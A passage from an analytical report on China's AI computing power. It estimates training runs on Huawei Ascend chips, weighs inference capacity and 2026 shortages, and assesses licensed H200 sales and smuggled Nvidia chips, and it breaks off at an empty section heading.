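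A developer that also has to run experiments and serve users would have much less left for final runs. A tenth of Huawei's output performs about 9.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 35% utilisation. If the developer split this as OpenAI does, with half for inference and a tenth of the remainder for final training runs, all its final runs in a year would total about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With MiniMax's larger share for final runs, they would total 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

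According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first known model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would pass that level by the start of 2027. So a Chinese developer with a tenth of the Ascends could sustain final runs as large as, or somewhat smaller than, those at the frontier in early 2025.

Using the whole output for one run would require a government order diverting the chips from every other buyer for at least three months. Chinese developers would lose time for experiments, and cloud companies would have no new Ascends for their customers. The run would also use 1.5 million chips, 30 times as many as the largest documented Ascend run.

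### Full training runs on Ascend chips

Analysts can estimate the size of a past run from the number of parameters and training tokens, without knowing how long the run took. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their specialised blocks, or experts. For these models, the calculation includes only the parameters used to process each token.

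The figures below are for full pretraining, in which a developer starts from random weights.

| Model | Chips | Active parameters | Tokens | Utilisation | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (April 2025) | 8,192 | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 52% | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (May 2025) | about 6,000 | 39 billion | 13.2 trillion (assumed) | 30% | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| LongCat-2.0 (June 2026) | over 50,000 | 48 billion | over 35 trillion | 9–17% (calculated) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

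Huawei trained both Pangu models itself. The Pangu Team's *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The team says training it took about 29% of the FLOP that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta put that run at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies about 1.1 × 10²⁵ for Pangu Ultra, consistent with the estimate in the table. On reasoning tests, Pangu Ultra scored about as well as DeepSeek-R1, then the best-known Chinese reasoning model.

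Pangu Ultra MoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active, according to Huawei's announcement of an open version, *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!* (2025). Its training system processed 1.46 million tokens per second. At that speed, training on 13.2 trillion tokens, the number used for Pangu Ultra, would take 105 days.

LongCat-2.0 comes from Meituan, a food delivery company. It has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, and Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the model's documentation, says that the training took millions of chip-days. In Meituan's own comparison, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on two of nine tests. 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, a Chinese news report, gives a lower token count of over 30 trillion, which would make the run about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It also gives the cluster's steady speed as more than a trillion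 tokens a day, from which we can estimate utilisation:

6 × 48 × 10⁹ × 10¹² / 86,400 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

Divided among 50,000 chips, that is about 67 trillion operations per second each.

Meituan has not named its chip supplier. But Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, reports that the company used a Huawei library for communication between chips. According to Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's own account, the cluster consisted of groups of up to 48 machines. With eight chips in each machine, a full group would have 384 chips, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, which uses 910Cs. If Meituan used 910Cs, which have a 16-bit peak of 780 trillion operations per second, utilisation would have been about 9%.

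This method leaves out some of the work, such as comparing tokens with one another in long texts. For Pangu Ultra MoE it gives 57 trillion operations per second per chip, or about 15% of the peak if a 910B is half a 910C. Huawei reports twice that utilisation. Doubling LongCat-2.0's figure to correct for the same gap gives 17%, about half the 35% used in the calculations above. If future runs do no better than 17%, Huawei's entire 2026 output could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, and a tenth of it about 1.3 × 10²⁶.

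Developers have published less detail about other Ascend runs. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Shi et al., 2025) describes a family of models with between 105 billion and over a trillion parameters, all trained from start to finish on Ascends. The report came out in December 2025, which casts doubt on Meituan's claim, relayed by Shen, that LongCat-2.0 is China's first trillion-parameter model trained entirely on domestic hardware. Z.ai and the speech-technology company iFlytek have also announced models trained on Ascends. But a model's size and the make of its chips are not enough to estimate its training FLOP, because a developer can train a very large model on few tokens.

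All these runs are better evidence about Huawei's chip designs and software than about Chinese chipmaking, because the 910B and 910C used foreign memory and many or all of them used TSMC dies. According to Tabbit, LongCat-2.0 was available under another name for two months before its release, so Meituan must have finished pretraining by about April, when Huawei had only just begun mass production of the 950. There is no public evidence yet of a large pretraining run on strictly domestic chips.

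### DeepSeek's attempt

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei's success with Pangu suggests that the chips did not make large runs impossible. A plausible explanation for the difference is that Huawei could design its models around the Ascend, whereas DeepSeek had developed its methods on Nvidia hardware.

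DeepSeek released its next flagship, V4-Pro, in April 2026. Shen reports that it relied on Chinese chips only for inference, so DeepSeek must have pretrained it on foreign hardware. V4-Pro has the same total number of parameters as LongCat-2.0, but the two companies made opposite choices of pretraining hardware within a few months of each other.

Other developers have since trained V4 further on Ascends. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training the V4 models on a CloudMatrix 384. The researchers continued pretraining on specialised data and then fine-tuned the models on examples, updating all the weights rather than a small subset. This is a serious test of the software, because the system has to hold and update an entire trillion-parameter model. But the researchers started from DeepSeek's trained weights, so the work does not show that Ascends could have trained V4 from scratch.

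### Immature software

CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, the software developers use to program Nvidia's chips. It includes kernels, the low-level routines that carry out operations such as multiplying matrices. When a developer invents a new kind of layer, someone has to write a fast kernel for it, or the chip sits idle much of the time. Leading AI companies have used CUDA for years, finding slow spots and reporting them to Nvidia. *SLAI T-Rex* describes how its team had to rewrite and merge several Ascend kernels, and built an AI agent to help optimise the harder ones.

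Huawei chose the shape of Pangu Ultra MoE to suit the hardware. The team simulated how fast about 10,000 possible designs would run on the 910B, and the predictions came within about 11% of measured times. A design with 61 layers trained almost 15% faster than an otherwise identical one with 66. The team also recommends making matrix dimensions multiples of 256, because the Ascend multiplies matrices in blocks of 16 by 16 and other sizes can leave part of the chip idle.

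Such tuning works well for a final run whose design is settled, but it helps less with research, where developers try many designs and discard most. Experiments take most of a developer's R&D computing power, so immature software may hold back research more than the utilisation of final runs suggests.

Epoch AI thinks CANN could improve because export controls push Chinese developers towards Ascends, and their work exposes problems that Huawei can fix in its software and its next chips. Unlike earlier Ascends, the 950 also supports a programming style similar to CUDA's. Meituan's run is some evidence of progress, because an outside company completed it a year after Huawei's own Pangu runs. But Epoch AI still puts CANN years behind CUDA.

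### Waiting for other chips

Large models do not fit on one chip, so developers split them up. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next group, as on an assembly line. The later groups have nothing to do until the first results arrive, and the earlier ones run out of work before the last results are through. If there are p groups and each batch of data comes in n pieces, the idle share is

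(p − 1) / (p − 1 + n)

Pangu Ultra used 8 groups. The team ran 128 copies of the model in parallel and divided a batch of 2,048 text sequences among them, so each copy received 16. With one continuous block of layers per group, the chips would have been idle for 7/(7 + 16), or about 30%, of the time. The team cut this to 7/(7 + 6 × 16), or 6.8%, by giving each group six separate, smaller sets of layers instead.

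The idle share rises again as the cluster grows. With four times as many chips and the same batch, each copy would receive only four sequences, and the idle share would rise to 7/(7 + 6 × 4), or 23%. Developers can use larger batches, but beyond some point these add little to what the model learns. Nvidia's customers have the same problem, but Chinese developers encounter it at a lower level of total computing power because they need more chips to reach that level.

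Mixture-of-experts models add another delay because their experts sit on different chips, so every layer has to send each token to the right ones and collect the results. In the cluster that trained Pangu Ultra, the eight Ascend chips in each server had fast links to one another, but the links between servers carried only 200 gigabits (25 GB) per second. For Pangu Ultra MoE, the team sent as little data as possible between servers, then distributed it to the experts over the fast links inside each server. It also scheduled these transfers to overlap with calculation.

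Some experts receive more tokens than others, and the other chips must wait for the busiest one. A common remedy is to drop the excess tokens, but in the team's tests this discarded about 8% of all tokens in a 718-billion-parameter model and made a smaller model learn less well. The team instead predicted which experts would be busy and moved them between chips to even out the load. *Pangu Ultra MoE* reports that, with all the changes together, utilisation rose from 18.9% on about 4,000 chips to 30% on about 6,000.

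### Chip failures

The chips in a training run work in step, so one failure can stop them all. Suppose a chip, with its share of the cables and power supplies, fails once in ten years. A run on 50,000 chips would then have about 14 failures a day, and a run on 1.5 million chips would have one every three and a half minutes. The developer regularly saves copies of the model and restarts from the latest one after a failure, but loses the work done since that copy was saved.

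According to 杨, Meituan cut its average daily failure rate by more than 70% with better handling of communication errors, automatic recovery, and software that lets the run continue when the number of chips changes. The company also had to guard against silent errors, in which a faulty chip flips a single bit and spoils a calculation without stopping the run. It wrote routines that always give the same output for the same input, so a mismatch between two runs of the same calculation reveals a fault. Meituan reports that training never went so wrong that it had to go back to an earlier version of the model.

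### Very large connected systems

Huawei mainly compensates for slow links by connecting many more chips at high speed. The CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascends, and each can send 400 GB per second to any other, 16 times the speed of the links between servers in Pangu Ultra's cluster. Nvidia's comparable system joins 72 chips at 900 GB per second each. Tabbit reports that connecting up to 48 machines this way sped up LongCat-2.0's pretraining by about 30%.

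Larger systems can also hold more of a model in memory. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights and the associated bookkeeping, or roughly 26 TB for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. A server with eight 910Cs has about 1 TB of memory, while a CloudMatrix 384 has 49 TB. Developers can spread a model over many small servers, as Huawei did for Pangu, but then more of the traffic between experts has to cross the slow links between servers. Huawei says that even running the open Pangu model takes at least 32 of the older 64 GB chips, or four servers.

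The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in the last quarter of 2026 and connects 8,192 chips. One SuperPoD could repeat LongCat-2.0's training run in about 40 days at 35% utilisation and in 8-bit arithmetic. The run on 100,000 chips described earlier would take 12 SuperPoDs.

It is uncertain whether the 8,192-chip system can reach that utilisation. In a CloudMatrix 384, all the chips can communicate at full speed at once. Huawei can't do this for 8,192 chips, so it connects 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Each chip can send 1 TB per second into the network, but data for a distant chip has to travel over shared connections, where it may slow down. Epoch AI notes that Huawei does not publish the bandwidth between the two halves of the system, which outsiders would need to judge how well it could train a model across all its chips. Developers may get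 good results if their software keeps most of the traffic within a rack or pod, which again depends on CANN.

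## Can Chinese-made chips serve AI models to very large numbers of users?

Chips with Chinese memory could probably handle ordinary chat for most of China's population, but they would fall far short of demand if each user also had AI agents working for hours a day. Chinese providers still ran short of capacity in 2026, partly because the chips best suited to running AI models for users were not due until the end of the year.

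### Why inference suits weaker chips

Inference consists of millions of separate requests, whereas a training run needs all its chips to work in step. A provider needs enough chips to hold one copy of the model and can then add copies to serve more users. If a chip fails, only the users of that copy are affected. A provider can therefore make up for weak chips by buying more of them.

One copy of a model may still occupy many chips. With a mixture-of-experts model, a provider can spread the experts out so that each chip holds only a few and applies them to many users' tokens. Epoch AI thinks this suits Huawei's large connected systems because the chips exchange very small messages, so it matters less that each link is slower than Nvidia's. However, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) attributes about 36% of the delay in tests of a DeepSeek model on that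 system to sending tokens to the experts and collecting the results.

Huawei also trails Nvidia by less in memory bandwidth, which limits decode, than in arithmetic, which limits prefill. Epoch AI expects the Ascends with Chinese HBM to have as much bandwidth as 0.3 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028. That is 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, compared with about 0.5% and 1% by arithmetic. Counting the 950PR, which has slower memory, would raise the 2026 share to a little over 3% if that memory is Chinese. All Ascends, including those with foreign memory, come to between 5% and 6%.

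But serving a popular model occupies chips every day, whereas a training run ends and frees its chips for other work. The chips for serving users come from the same stock that researchers use, and OpenAI used about half of its stock to serve customers in 2025.

### From bandwidth to users

DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Suppose each weight takes up one byte. (DeepSeek stores many of them in half a byte, so this is cautious.) An Ascend 950DT reads 4,000 GB per second, so for a single user it can write at most

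4,000 / 49 ≈ 82 tokens per second.

Providers get many more tokens per second from each chip by batching, which means working on many users' answers at once so that each weight the chip fetches is used for several of them. For one user running DeepSeek-R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, on Huawei's older Ascend 910 chips, the same formula gives about 86 tokens per second per chip. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured 1,943 with batching, or 22 times as many. Each chip worked on about 97 answers at once, and each user received 20 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read.

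If batching helps the 950DT as much, it writes about 82 × 22 ≈ 1,800 tokens per second. At half their capacity on average, because demand falls at night, the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM that Epoch AI expects for 2026 would write

240,000 × 1,800 × 86,400 × 0.5 ≈ 1.9 × 10¹³ tokens a day.

| Use | Tokens written per user per day | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent chat | 10,000 | 1.9 billion |
| Long reasoning | 100,000 | 190 million |
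| Agents | 1,000,000 | 19 million |

The chips also have to process prompts. Zuo and colleagues measured 6,688 prompt tokens per second per chip, which used about a third of the chip's peak arithmetic rate. At the same utilisation, a 950PR could process around 3,400 prompt tokens per second for V4-Pro. Huawei's planned 750,000 950PRs could then process almost six prompt tokens for every token the 950DTs generate, which is probably enough for chat.

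Agents are harder to serve because they reread the same files and records at every step. A provider can avoid reprocessing this text by keeping the KV cache, the model's intermediate results for the text so far. Without caching, an agent could easily have to process more than six prompt tokens for each token it writes, and the chips' arithmetic speed would become the limit.

The KV cache also takes up bandwidth, because the chip has to read it for every new token. With batching, the chip can read the weights once for many conversations, but it still has to read each conversation's KV cache separately. Zuo and colleagues tested conversations of about 4,000 tokens, so the estimates in the table are too high for agents that work with hundreds of thousands of tokens. DeepSeek designed V4 to reduce this problem. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro's KV cache is a tenth the size of its predecessor's.

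Generating answers faster takes more chip capacity. When the team required a token every 15 milliseconds instead of every 50, each chip could work on only about eight answers at once, and its output fell to 538 tokens per second. A provider short of chips therefore has reason to serve users more slowly. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that many users found Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, noticeably slower than the top American models.

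Huawei's own engineers produced these measurements, and others may not get the same results. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash on 16 Ascend 910s. Yu had to apply twelve patches to Huawei's serving software and turn off several features meant to make it faster, because they gave wrong results or crashed. Under sustained load, low-level faults repeatedly stopped the service.

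*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) gives a more favourable account. It found that only Huawei's and Nvidia's software ran V4 properly on the day of its release, and that AMD's was close to unusable. Part of DeepSeek's official service has run on Huawei chips since that day. Yu's account is compatible with this one. Huawei worked closely with DeepSeek before the release, according to the South China Morning Post, whereas Yu was trying combinations of features that Huawei had barely tested.

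More efficient models may add capacity faster than new factories do. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a model with 8 to 16 billion active parameters performs about as well as V4-Pro before post-training. At 16 billion, the single-user limit on a 950DT rises from 82 to 250 tokens per second, within five months of V4's release. This lets the same Chinese chips serve more people, but it does little to close the gap with American developers, who can use similar methods.

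### Orders and shortages in 2026

Chinese internet companies wanted Ascends mainly to run DeepSeek's models. Before V4 came out in April, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of 950PRs, and the chip's price rose 20% in a few weeks, according to The Information. After the release, Reuters reported that these companies were seeking more and that firms that rent out computing power were also rushing to place orders. Tom's Hardware credits V4 with much of the demand behind Huawei's expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue.

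The companies that serve the models ran short of computing power:

- **April:** DeepSeek blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity" for V4-Pro's price, up to 12 times that of V4-Flash, according to a Reuters story carried by Geo.tv (2026).
- **July:** Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3, because demand had come close to the limits of its capacity. DeepSeek had a four-hour outage. Xu (2026), in *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*, reports that the company blamed the year's interruptions on too little computing power and on systems that weren't resilient enough.
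- **November:** DeepSeek began limiting free users. Some reached a daily quota in less than two hours, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*, and the company also cut the length of text they could enter.

Prices are more ambiguous evidence. DeepSeek cut V4-Pro's price by 75% in May, then raised it in August from $0.87 to $3.96 per million output tokens at peak hours, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) put the largest increase, for prompt text already in the cache, at 1,100%. Tencent's cloud business and Z.ai also raised prices several times during the year. But *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) described a deepening price war in June and reported that analysts expected further cuts as the cost of serving models fell. *Chinese AI firms shift toward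 monetization* (Chen, 2026) linked the later increases to companies' search for more sustainable returns on their investments.

DeepSeek charges double during Beijing working hours, which is better evidence of scarcity because it encourages customers to use the chips when they would otherwise be idle. Moonshot's pause is stronger evidence still, because a company with spare capacity would be unlikely to turn away paying customers.

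The shortage also depends on what DeepSeek chooses to charge. Anthropic's Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens (Fortune, 2026), more than 12 times V4-Pro's new peak price. DeepSeek could probably end its shortage by charging much more, but it would lose many users.

DeepSeek's traffic gives a sense of how many chips are needed. According to Yicai Global, one version of V4.1-Flash handled 59.2 trillion tokens in a week in November on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, or about 98 million tokens per second. Generating all of them would take about 50,000 chips at the speed that Zuo and colleagues measured, or 18,000 950DTs if the threefold gain from the smaller model holds. Most were probably prompt tokens, which take less work. DeepSeek's app and direct customers add to the load, but its planned 160,000 950DTs would add a very large amount of capacity.

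Few of those chips could have been in service when the shortages occurred, because Huawei planned to release the 950DT only in the last quarter of 2026. Until then, providers had to use 950PRs, older Ascends and whatever Nvidia chips they could get. The shortages therefore reflect all the computing power these companies had, and don't show how well the newest Ascends serve users. Shortages also occur outside China, as Anthropic's costly short-term capacity shows, but a Chinese company with the same money would find fewer advanced chips to buy.

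### Why better models need inference too

A shortage of inference capacity can also slow the development of new models. An industry insider told Yicai Global that DeepSeek may have to trade off training, paid services and free chat. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) reported in November that Chinese developers, short of computing power, were looking to applications and other products for growth while their models improved more slowly. The shortage plausibly contributed to the slower pace, but this is hard to prove from outside the companies.

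Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so how well they perform depends partly on how much computing power they use for inference. DeepSeek found that V4-Flash, which has about a quarter of V4-Pro's active parameters, did about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it could use more tokens for reasoning. A developer can therefore partly substitute inference for a larger model, but needs the extra computing power every time someone asks a hard question. Researchers also need it when they test a new model on thousands of such questions.

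Reinforcement learning needs even more inference. The model attempts a problem several times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. The model learns mostly from text it has just written, so the developer has to run decode on a large scale during training. DeepSeek trained separate specialist versions of V4 this way for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks. It then combined them by having a single model write its own answers and training it to match how the specialists would have continued them, which takes yet more inference.

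Suppose a developer has V4-Pro attempt 100,000 problems 16 times each, using 30,000 tokens per attempt. At 1,800 tokens per second each, 1,000 950DTs would take about seven and a half hours to generate the 4.8 × 10¹⁰ tokens. If the problems are agent tasks that take a million tokens per attempt, the same number of attempts would take more than ten days. The developer can't generate all the attempts for a long training run in advance, because they have to come from a recent version of the model.

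Reinforcement learning suits Chinese chips better than pretraining does. The model's attempts at problems are independent, so a developer can spread them over many weak chips. DeepSeek's system also records each token as the model generates it, so it can resume an interrupted attempt. In principle, a company could use its chips for reinforcement learning at night and to serve customers during the day.

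It could also generate the attempts on Ascends and update the weights on Nvidia chips. But different chips can round numbers differently, so the model generating the attempts would no longer behave exactly like the one being trained. Shan and colleagues explain that DeepSeek worked hard to make its calculations repeatable, even at some loss of speed, because small mismatches can make reinforcement learning unstable. Splitting the work between two makes of chip would make that consistency much harder to keep.

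## How much Nvidia computing power reaches China itself?

Mainland China has roughly 1.2 million H100e of foreign AI chips, nearly all of them from Nvidia, and smugglers probably brought in more than half. The smuggled part is so uncertain that the total could be from about 0.8 to 2.1 million. The central estimate is more than twice Huawei's strictly domestic output for 2026, but less than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Licensed sales of the H200, which many observers expected to transform the supply in 2026, probably account for only about 80,000.

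### What China bought before each tightening

The October 2022 controls restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, which kept roughly the arithmetic speed of its A100 and H100 but had slower links. When the October 2023 update restricted those too, Nvidia designed the H20, with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic rate but a lot of memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk estimates how many of each chip Chinese customers bought legally:

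| Chip | Main period of sale | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | After October 2023, to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | Various | 35,500 | 22,000 |
| All | | 1,966,000 | about 460,000 |

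The 90% interval for the total is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide, so China's share is hard to isolate. The estimate does not subtract chips that have worn out, and the oldest chips are now about six years old.

H100e is a poor measure of the H20, which ChinaTalk considers arguably better than an H100 at serving users. If each H20 counts as one H100 for decode, the 1.5 million H20s have about five times the bandwidth of all the Ascend chips with Chinese HBM that Epoch AI expects in 2026. China's legal stock is therefore much more useful for running models than for training them.

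The US stopped unlicensed H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed course in July. By then the obstacle was China's own restrictions on H20 imports, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). China restricted H200 imports too.

### The H200, from approval to halt

The H200 has the same logic die as the H100 but more and faster memory, according to the American think tank IFP. Each therefore counts as one H100e, but it runs models faster than an H100. McGuire calls it the most powerful AI chip the United States has ever approved for export to China, with over six times the processing power of the H20.

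The Trump administration announced the approval on 8 December 2025. In January it began reviewing export applications case by case, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. The chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, were to go to China through the United States, which would charge a 25% tariff on them. By May, Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

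For months, almost no Nvidia H200 chips reached China. The newsletter AI Central reports that in April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. It attributes this to contradictory rules, because US licences required the chips to stay in China while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad. In July a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

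Beijing then loosened its limits slightly. The Information reported in July that officials had told companies they could buy some H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese chips for inference where possible. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries by August, under import licences that China grants case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that they had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. Hong Kong may have been the only place that satisfied both governments, since it is part of China but has its own customs border.

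*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne on 6 November, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong and that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. At 35% utilisation, 10,000 H200s perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, or 6% of Grok 4's training run. The 600,000 in Hong Kong could perform 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time, more than three times that run.

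Eleven days later Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason for halting shipments. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter includes no such sales (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate about the H200, had found commentators warning that supply could be interrupted again even after Washington approved the sales.

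### Do these figures fit together?

Nvidia's revenue fits the reported deliveries to the mainland, but not the stockpile in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's source said that an H200 server with eight chips cost over 6 million yuan on the unofficial market in October, about three times as much as a year earlier. The earlier price works out at about $300,000 per server, or $37,500 per chip including its share of the server. Suppose Nvidia charged $30,000 for the chip alone. Then

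$2.4 billion / $30,000 = 80,000 chips.

At $20,000 per chip, the figure would be 120,000, and at $37,500 it would be 64,000. If eight companies received 10,000 chips each, the deliveries would match the central figure of 80,000. But 600,000 chips at $30,000 each would have brought in $18 billion. For those sales to total only $2.4 billion, Nvidia would have had to charge $4,000 per chip.

Nvidia could not have recorded the rest much earlier either, since it had no such revenue by April and Kessler still described the quantity as very small in July. The most likely explanation is that most of the stockpile was unsold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip companies normally record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. If Nvidia still owned the chips in Hong Kong, they would not appear in its sales. It had reason to build up stock,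 because Huang said in March that Nvidia was starting up H200 production for Chinese customers.

Nvidia may also have sold the chips to distributors and recorded the sales under another country or category. Or the 600,000 figure, which comes from two anonymous people, may be wrong or include chips that were only on order. Nvidia's accounts are the stronger evidence, so 80,000 is a reasonable estimate of the licensed H200s that reached Chinese customers. Some of these may be in Hong Kong, so the number in use on the mainland could be lower.

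### Orders for a weaker chip

Chinese companies also ordered millions of RTX Pro 5500s, workstation cards that Nvidia can sell them without exceeding the US limits. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported in October that those three companies had ordered more than three million. The Korean news article *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026) reported that orders from all Chinese companies exceeded six million, and that Nvidia could make at most three million for the whole world in 2027.

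Nvidia reportedly told some customers to expect 5 to 10% of what they had ordered. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* later put the share at 1%. If each card has about as much computing power as an H20, or 0.15 H100e, filling 10% of the orders would add 90,000 H100e and filling 1% would add 9,000. Commercial deliveries start only in 2027.

The orders are good evidence of scarcity, though the total is probably inflated, because buyers who expect to receive only a fraction of their order have reason to ask for more than they need. Kwon notes that Chinese companies shunned a similar Nvidia card in 2025 because they thought it too expensive for its performance. Its price in China has since doubled.

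### Smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so analysts start with known cases and guess how many they are missing. Epoch AI lists allegations from court documents and press investigations that add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, by the end of 2025. Two cases make up almost 90% of the computing power:

- **Supermicro.** US prosecutors charged several employees of this American server maker with diverting $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company, which passed them on to China through brokers. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100e. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, but it also says that most of the servers went there.
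- **Megaspeed.** This Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, according to press reports. The missing 50,000 chips would be worth about 111,000 H100e. The evidence that they went to China is weaker than in the Supermicro case, and the imported chips that stayed abroad may legally serve Chinese customers over the internet.

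The other cases are much smaller. In one, a company called Hao Global exported 1,776 H100s that are believed to have reached China, according to a plea deal. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes how prosecutors have used encrypted messages in some of these cases. Most of the larger allegations are still unproven in court.

To get from the allegations to a total, Epoch AI discounts them for error and then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks has come to light. Suppose that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China. With the smaller cases, that makes about 190,000 H100e. If such reports are 80% accurate and reveal 25% of all smuggling, both Epoch AI's central assumptions, the total is

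190,000 × 0.8 / 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's own simulation of this side gives a median of 530,000. But the detection rate is little more than a guess, based partly on how often the authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. A rate of 10% would give 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% would give 190,000.

Epoch AI's second method starts from the sellers in China. Journalists found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024, and Epoch assumes each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds about a fifth for buyers who arranged their own imports, which gives a median of 700,000 H100e. Averaging the two simulations gives the headline estimate of 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

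| Estimate of smuggled H100e | 2024 | 2025 | Total | 90% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

(The medians for the two years need not add up to the median for the total.)

The two estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because both draw on an earlier study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security. That study estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk counts each of these as one H100e, although some were older A100s. It raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of the Supermicro case, so another large prosecution could easily change these numbers again.

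Customs records are a better check because they don't depend on journalists or prosecutors. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, about $17,700, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of the gap may have legitimate causes, and some of these servers probably also appear in the known cases. Still, a gap this large in trade with one country makes the lowest smuggling estimates hard to believe.

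C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found more evidence in Chinese government records that restricted Nvidia chips reach Chinese users. It identified direct purchases by universities and research institutes as one of three probable routes.

Smuggled chips may be less useful than the same number of legal ones. Nvidia does not service them, and many sellers deal in a few hundred at a time, too few for a large training run. No comparable estimate exists for 2026 yet. AsiaOne's source said servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were selling for over 20 million yuan each in October. High prices show smugglers were not meeting demand, but the cause could be stricter enforcement, growing demand, or both.

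### What forecasters expected for 2026

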